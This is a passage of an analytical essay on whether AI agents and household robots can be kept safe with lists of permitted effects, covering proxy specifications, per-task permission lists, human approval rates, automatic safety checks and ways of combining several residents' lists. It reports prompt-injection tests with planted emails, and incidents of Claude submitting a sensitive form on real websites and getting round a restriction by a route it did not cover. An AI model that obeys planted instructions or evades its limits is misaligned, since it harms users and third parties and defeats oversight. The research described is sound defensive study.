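The hard part is defining the terms. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm. A designer can often substitute a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with harm. But the correlation may break down once an AI optimizes against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The specification may therefore have to be very accurate if the AI is a strong planner.

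This weakens the case for rough entries. Suppose a list counts a dish as intact if the robot's camera detects no crack in it. A robot that saves time by stacking dishes roughly will learn to stack them in ways that crack the undersides, out of the camera's view. The list doesn't reward breaking dishes, but the task rewards speed, and the camera check leaves hidden cracks unpenalized.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a cautious alternative, a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as the AI having no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. That example is similar to a very short whitelist and limits the AI's usefulness in the same way.

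A proof also depends on the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each of *n* steps is at most ε, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 percent.

Checking a proof is comparatively easy once it has been found. Dalrymple and colleagues said that a few hundred lines of code can do it, and they expected AI to take over much of the proof-finding. That would make it easier to check a plan against a list, but the designer still wouldn't know whether the list was right. They suggested that AI could help with this too, by looking for cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

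### Lists written by a model for each task

Software agents already work under lists of permitted commands, but one list rarely suits every task. An assistant needs to send email when its user asks it to write to Alice, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) had a language model write a new list for each task. In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent emails from work. The list permits the agent to send email with "urgent" in the subject line from Alice's account to work addresses, and forbids it to delete anything. The model also writes a short reason for each rule. A simple program then checks every command against the rules and blocks any command they don't allow.

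Alice can easily check that this list keeps her email within the company. But the rule doesn't restrict the body of a message, so a rude or mistaken reply would pass as long as its subject line contained the right word.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four arrangements on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no list, 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, and 12.0 with lists written for each task. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes, although that policy is the easiest to check.

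The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. The unrestricted agent did so even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With a list for each task, the agent could forward the messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the requests in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one planted message. Tsai and Bagdasarian say the lists are only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the task. So automating the writing of lists still requires information about values, but the model supplies it instead of the user.

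A list may also have to grow during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. At first, the list permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more permissions. But one of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

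Progent has a language model propose each change to the list, and a separate program uses logic to determine whether the new list permits anything that the old one did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any expansion needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with planted attacks, only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

A program can prove that a list has grown without any information about human values, but somebody still has to decide whether the new permission is acceptable.

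Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second collection. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the list, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo lists and each expansion, no attack succeeded. These results are mainly about enforcement, because the attacks called for actions like stealing data, which nobody would want on the list. They show much less about whether a model can write good entries when people's wishes are unclear.

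Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve expansions they should refuse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews Progent and concludes that writing the rules by hand is also error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding faulty or overlapping rules.

### How carefully people approve requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has been a large test of whether people check permissions when a program asks for them one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of its requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

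Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work and, at some point, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a language model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

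The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic was using the results to promote the automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session. That decline matters for writing a list because each approval is a small entry, even if it covers only one command. Requiring three independent approvals for each entry would not help much with testers like these. If each lets through 86 percent of dangerous commands, about 65 percent will still get past all three.

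People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections may have been about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that an owner might check one short list at the start of a job more carefully than fifty requests during it.

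Users who write their own lists often make them very broad. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that permits some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. An entry such as "May run Python" is easy to read and enforce, but a list of such entries is almost impossible to check, because a Python program can delete files, send data or change almost anything else on the computer.

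Anthropic has also measured how often its automatic check raises false alarms. A fixed list permits commands that only read files, and Claude may edit files within the project. A language model judges most other actions in two stages. The first stage, which leans toward blocking, stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6 percent of a set of 52 actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. Adding it reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

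For 10,000 ordinary actions, these rates give 850 false alarms after the first stage and 40 after the second. Yudkowsky's ten checkers could not review 850 in a day, but they could examine all 40 in detail. However, adding the second stage more than doubles the number of unwanted actions that get through. The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change to shared code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Such mistakes come more from how the list of permitted effects is written or interpreted than from a failure to detect effects.

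### Restrictions on routes and on results

Enforcement can fail even when the restriction is clear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In other cases, Claude got around a restriction by using a route that the restriction did not cover. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

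Zhang and colleagues' planner rules out every state in which a locked feature has changed, however the robot might get there. It can do this because it has a complete model of a small room. An agent on the internet has no such model, so its designers usually restrict tools, commands and addresses instead, and have to think of each route to an unwanted result separately. A list of permitted commands can therefore leave a route open, as a blacklist can, even though it blocks every command it doesn't mention.

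Writing the list is also a problem in the form example, because an entry for "blank form becomes submitted form" would permit the agent to submit both practice forms and real ones. To separate them, the designer has to know that somebody may read the real form and act on it, and the agent has to be able to tell which kind it is looking at.

Anthropic responded with a much simpler rule, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). That rule is easy to check, but it prevents an agent from doing any task that needs the live web.

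## Who writes the list and whose tolerance it records

Whoever writes a list of permitted effects often decides how much change other people have to put up with. Anthropic could take its own evaluations offline without asking anybody, but the websites Claude had acted on belonged to other people. Even the two-entry list for washing dishes records somebody's view that wet dishes on the counter are acceptable.

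The list's author could be the company that develops the agent, the person who uses it, or the people it affects. A designer could also try to infer the list from how people have already arranged the world.

### Developers and users

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what the agent can do, and can write one list for a million households, but knowing what each household would mind is much harder. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) treat tolerance of side effects as specific to each user. They also name cultural differences between developers and users as one reason an agent's model of its surroundings may be incomplete. For example, a developer who wears shoes indoors may see no harm in a robot that rolls in from the garden with dirty wheels.

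Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, has three goals, including preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A developer with both goals might leave a harmless change off the list because it could embarrass the company.

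Users know their own homes and can weigh a side effect against the trouble of avoiding it. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot has to push a box across a room with a rug in the way. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer a dirty rug. But users can also be too willing to accept damage to other people's property. A tenant in a hurry might let the robot scratch the landlord's floor.

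### What users would put up with

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people's attitudes to side effects that are unpleasant but not dangerous. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, report that the researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them to the main survey. All 300 were over 30, because earlier research suggested that older participants take such surveys more seriously. After discarding incomplete answers and those finished in under a minute, the researchers analyzed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. (The slides for Saisubramanian's talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021) give 183 for each.)

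| Side effect | Share willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| The robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 76.7 percent |
| The car drives fast through potholes and gives a bumpy ride | 87.8 percent |
| The car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.2 percent |

Participants' tolerance of the side effects averaged 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car on a scale from 1 to 5. About half the participants said the side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34 percent for the robot and 43 percent for the car said they might trust the system less if the problem continued.

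These answers are a reason not to give every household the same list. An entry permitting water on the wall would suit about three quarters of the 180 participants, but about 42 would get wet walls they had not agreed to. Many participants would also change their surroundings instead of restricting the robot. About 74 percent were willing to put a protective sheet on the surface, and 64 percent of those would pay $10 for it.

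The survey's questions were hypothetical, and every side effect they described fell on the person answering. Saisubramanian's slides begin with a car splashing pedestrians as it drives through a puddle, but the survey covered only passengers' discomfort. It therefore shows how much inconvenience users would accept for themselves, but not how much the driver behind them would accept when their car brakes hard.

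### Counting the effects on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed that an agent should take account of how its actions affect others' welfare and their ability to act. They trained agents on a reward that includes other people's (or agents') expected rewards, each multiplied by what they call a caring coefficient. With one other person, the reward is roughly:

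total reward = *α*₁ × (the agent's own reward) + *α*₂ × (the other person's expected reward)

In one simulated world, two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90. With *α*₁ set at 1, the first agent keeps the key if *α*₂ is below 1/90 and returns it if *α*₂ is higher. When *α*₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, so the first loses 8 points and the second gains 8.

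Very high coefficients can make the agent unfair to somebody else. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to one of them, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The first agent walks through the garden if it gives the gardener no weight, and goes around if its coefficient for the gardener is 1. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the 20 points the fence saves the gardener now count as 200. The third agent then has to take the longer path too.

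The designer also has to choose how to combine people's interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. When the agent maximizes the others' average reward, it leaves the doll close to most of them. When it considers the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest player has the shortest walk. When it is penalized for making anyone worse off and gets no credit for making anyone better off, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one player worse off.

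These methods give affected people some influence without asking them to write anything, but somebody still has to estimate what they want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve that problem, and they ran all their tests in small simulated worlds. They also acknowledged that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If one resident rates a scratched table at −5 and another at −500, the difference may come from how they use numbers.

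A whitelist avoids this difficulty because it needs only a yes or no from each person. But those answers don't record how strongly people feel, so one resident's mild dislike of a new smell counts as much as another's asthma.

### Preferences in an unbroken vase

If a robot could work out what people care about by looking at their house, nobody would have to answer questions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the method mentioned earlier for doing this. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

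The method considers different preferences that Alice might have. For each, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it:

*p*(present state, given her preferences) = sum, over every past that ends in the present state, of *p*(that past, given her preferences)

It then looks for the preferences that best explain the state of the room. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 20 percent chance of breaking it on each crossing, and it survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If she does care, the chance is 1 percent per crossing, and the vase survives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A robot that started with even odds should now assign a probability of about 89 percent to Alice caring.

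Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small simulated rooms. With their method, the robot avoided both the vase and a toy train moving around a track. A robot penalized for any difference from the starting state immediately broke the train to stop it from moving.

In another test, Alice had started with two batteries, but one was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that it could put the remaining battery into the train when the power ran low. Both impact penalties counted doing so as a side effect. In effect, the method added an entry to a whitelist without anyone writing it. But it also inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because a dislike of batteries would explain the missing one almost as well as a wish to keep the train running.

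The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. The vase would have survived there whether or not she cared about it, so its being intact was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she might have broken the vase, and left the vase alone.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of how each room worked and a list of relevant features, neither of which is available in a real house. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive search through possible pasts with learned models that simulate them backwards. In a physics simulator, this method could reproduce a skill from a single state in a demonstration of it. That makes the approach more practical, although learning a skill is a different task from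 learning what to leave alone.

### What the status quo leaves out

A robot that learns from the state of a house also learns from whoever had the power to arrange it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees a spotless carpet and can reasonably infer that people have avoided walking on it. But if a landlord has forbidden the tenants to use that room, the carpet's condition reflects only the landlord's wishes.

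The method can also infer that people are content with something they were unable to change. Suppose a roof has leaked for years. A robot that knows the residents can't afford repairs should infer nothing from the leak, just as it should infer nothing from a vase that Alice never passed. If its model wrongly assumes that they could have fixed the roof, it will infer that they don't mind the water. To avoid this, the designer has to know what people were free to do, which may be harder to find out than what they want.

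People may also value things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their method would not infer that people want it there. They considered this limitation unimportant for household robots but possibly important for more capable AI.

They also noted that preferences inferred in this way usually favor keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires some change. They therefore added the two rewards together, with a weight that the designer sets. That weight determines how far a new instruction can override the way people lived before.

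Alice lived alone in these tests, but Shah and colleagues suggested that later work could model a room as shaped by several people with different goals. A shared kitchen often contains a compromise that none of its users would have chosen, and a robot can't tell who gave up what just by looking at the kitchen.

### Three lists for one kitchen

If several people share a robot, they could each write a list and then combine the lists. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo consider 30 possible changes. Ana permits 12, Ben 15 and Cleo 20. All three permit 6 of the changes, at least two permit 14, and at least one permits 27.

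| Rule for the shared list | Changes permitted | Permitted over somebody's objection |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 6 | 0 |
| At least two must agree | 14 | 8 |
| One is enough | 27 | 21 |

The residents' answers are the same in every row, but the longest list has more than four times as many entries as the shortest. Whoever chooses the rule therefore affects the list far more than a resident who changes one answer.

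Majority voting can also permit a sequence of changes that most residents would reject. In the earlier example, one owner approved two steps for different reasons and ended up with a car park. With several people, this can happen even if each person's list is consistent. Suppose Ana lets the robot move the old books from the shelf into boxes in the hall so she can paint the shelf, but she doesn't want it to give them away. Cleo wants the books to stay on the shelf, but if they end up in the hall, she would rather the robot gave them away. Ben is happy with both steps and the result.

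| Change | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved books become boxed books | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boxed books become donated books | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shelved books become donated books | No | Yes | No | No |

The robot may take both steps, so it can give away all the books even though only Ben accepts that outcome. Requiring only one approval can lead to even worse outcomes. If Ben moved out, the list would still permit both steps, and nobody would accept the result.

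A unanimous list doesn't create this problem. Call a list closed if, whenever it permits *x* to become *y* and *y* to become *z*, it also permits *x* to become *z*. Suppose all three residents have closed lists, and the unanimous list permits *x* to become *y* and *y* to become *z*. Then each resident's list permits both changes and, because it is closed, also permits *x* to become *z*, so the unanimous list does too. The same proof works for any number of people.

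The residents could keep majority voting if the robot also compared each object with its original condition. It would then leave the boxes in the hall, because a majority rejects "shelved books become donated books". But Cleo objects to boxes in the hall, so she would be worse off than if the robot had never started.

### The price of a veto

Unanimity gives every resident a veto. However permissive Ben and Cleo become, the shared list can never have more than Ana's 12 entries. If a fourth resident moves in and refuses everything, it has none. (The newcomer also shortens the majority list from 14 entries to 6, because a majority of four is three.)

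Unanimous tolerance quickly becomes rare as a group grows. If each person independently has a 76.7 percent chance of tolerating water on the wall, as in the survey, the chance that everyone tolerates it is about 45 percent for three residents and about 7 percent for ten. People who live together probably have more similar tastes than this assumes, so the true figures may be higher.

A veto most benefits people who are content with things as they are. Suppose a resident who uses a wheelchair wants the robot to move a heavy table out of the hallway, and another resident likes the table where it is. If every resident must agree, the table stays. The same rule would have kept the hallway clear if the table had started in the other room, so the outcome depends on where the table was when the residents made their lists.

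A veto also gives people a reason to refuse changes they don't mind, in the hope of getting something in return. Many agreements that require unanimity have this weakness, but it matters less for a dishwashing robot than for one that repairs the roof of a shared building.

### One book and two shelves

The residents could avoid many vetoes if each controlled the list for their own room. But this kind of freedom can conflict with a very weak demand for efficiency, which is that a rule should never choose an outcome when everybody prefers some other one. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule can both meet this demand and give at least two people the final say over some personal matter, if the rule has to work whatever people's preferences are.

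Sen's example was a single copy of a racy novel. Suppose a robot can put the book on Ana's shelf or Ben's, or leave it in its box, and whoever gets the book will read it. Ana disapproves of the book and most wants nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben would most like to make Ana read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and he least wants it to go unread.

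| Outcome | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The book stays in the box | Best | Worst |
| Ana reads it | Middle | Best |
| Ben reads it | Worst | Middle |

Ana and Ben each control their own shelf. Ana would rather leave the book in the box than read it, so the robot may not give it to her. Ben would rather read the book than leave it in the box, so the robot gives it to him. But both would prefer that Ana read it instead of Ben.

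This only slightly weakens the case for whitelists as a safety measure. The residents miss an outcome they would both prefer, but the robot puts nothing on a shelf whose owner objects. Ana could also offer to read the book if Ben agrees not to. The conflict arises only because each of them cares what the other reads. A designer may decide that such preferences shouldn't count, but that is also a value judgment.

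Separate spheres also cover only part of a house. Noise and smells pass through walls, and the residents share the kitchen, so they would still need a rule for combining their answers there.

### Leaving room to renegotiate

People who agree on a list today may want a different one next year. Turner's 2021 talk *Conservative agency with multiple stakeholders* considers an agent that serves two people, one who wants coffee and one who wants tea. The agent makes one cup of each per turn, but can switch permanently to making two cups of one drink.

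Suppose the two people agree to give each cup of coffee a weight of 0.6 and each cup of tea 0.4. Making one cup of each is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 per turn, while making two cups of coffee is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent makes only coffee from then on. If the tea drinker later acquires a diamond that the coffee drinker badly wants, the tea drinker can't trade it for a change in what the agent makes.

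Turner proposed adding a term that rewards the agent for staying able to serve each person's goals, so that it keeps making both drinks until someone gives it a new objective. Turner had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and had not thought much about cases with more than two people.

A whitelist could protect later negotiations more simply, by requiring unanimity for permanent changes and a majority for other changes. In this example, the tea drinker could veto the permanent switch. The residents would still have to decide what counts as permanent, since a felled tree may grow back in 50 years.

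### Who may authorize a side effect

AI companies already have rules about whose permission counts. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the people who may direct a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The ranking does not include people who are affected but give no instructions, but the model should still account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected.

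A neighbor's interests count, but the neighbor doesn't direct the model, so the model has to judge what the neighbor would mind. It wouldn't have to if the residents and their neighbors wrote the list together.

The Model Spec also differs from a whitelist in how it treats effects that nobody mentioned. Under a whitelist, an agent would have to avoid those effects or ask about them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model acting on incomplete instructions should fill in the details while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

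Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticized many of the new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. A request that helps the user but harms a neighbor can be such a case.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also gives the developer the most trust, generally followed by operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and then users. Claude should also care about the people its actions affect. It should not take high-stakes actions on its own that the developer, operators or users have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A whitelist is stricter because it also rules out unlisted actions that nobody would object to.

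Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task. A model must fail rather than work around its rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). This resembles a flat prohibition on unlisted effects. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Developers have a practical reason to give their own instructions priority over users'. Otherwise, a user could authorize an agent to harm strangers, who have no way to instruct it. But this protects strangers only as well as the developer understands and cares about their interests.

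### The same choice on more questions

Choosing who writes the list is itself a value choice. Facts about dishes and robots don't determine whether a landlord's answer should outweigh a tenant's, or whether two residents may overrule a third. A critic could say that the designer has to decide whose values matter before writing the first entry.

Defenders can reply that a full objective requires the same decision, applied to more questions. Ana, Ben and Cleo each gave 30 yes-or-no answers. To rank 30 outcomes, they would have to settle up to 435 pairwise comparisons, and majority voting might not produce a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks *x* first, then *y*, then *z*, while Ben's order is *y*, *z*, *x* and Cleo's is *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, so every outcome loses a majority vote to another. A full objective also needs scores,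 which brings back the problem of comparing one resident's −5 with another's −500.

A list can also leave disagreements unresolved. The unanimous list excludes the 21 changes that the residents disagree about and the 3 that nobody wants, but the robot can still make the other 6. A full objective has to score the disputed outcomes too, even if it gives them equal scores.

This reply is a good answer to the information claim, because a designer can combine three lists without knowing why anyone answered as they did. It is a weaker defense of the list's neutrality, because when the robot refuses a disputed change, things stay as they are, which is what the objectors wanted. Having fewer questions also doesn't make each one less important. The answer to a single question, such as whether to move the table out of the hallway, may determine whether one of the residents can get to the front door.

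If Armstrong is right that people largely agree about low impact, it will matter little who writes the list for entries such as smashing vases. It matters more for entries on which people differ, and people may seem to agree when they don't. Suppose the developer asks all three residents whether "clutter becomes stored clutter" is acceptable. They may all say yes, but Ana may be thinking of Ben's magazines and Ben of Ana's shoes.
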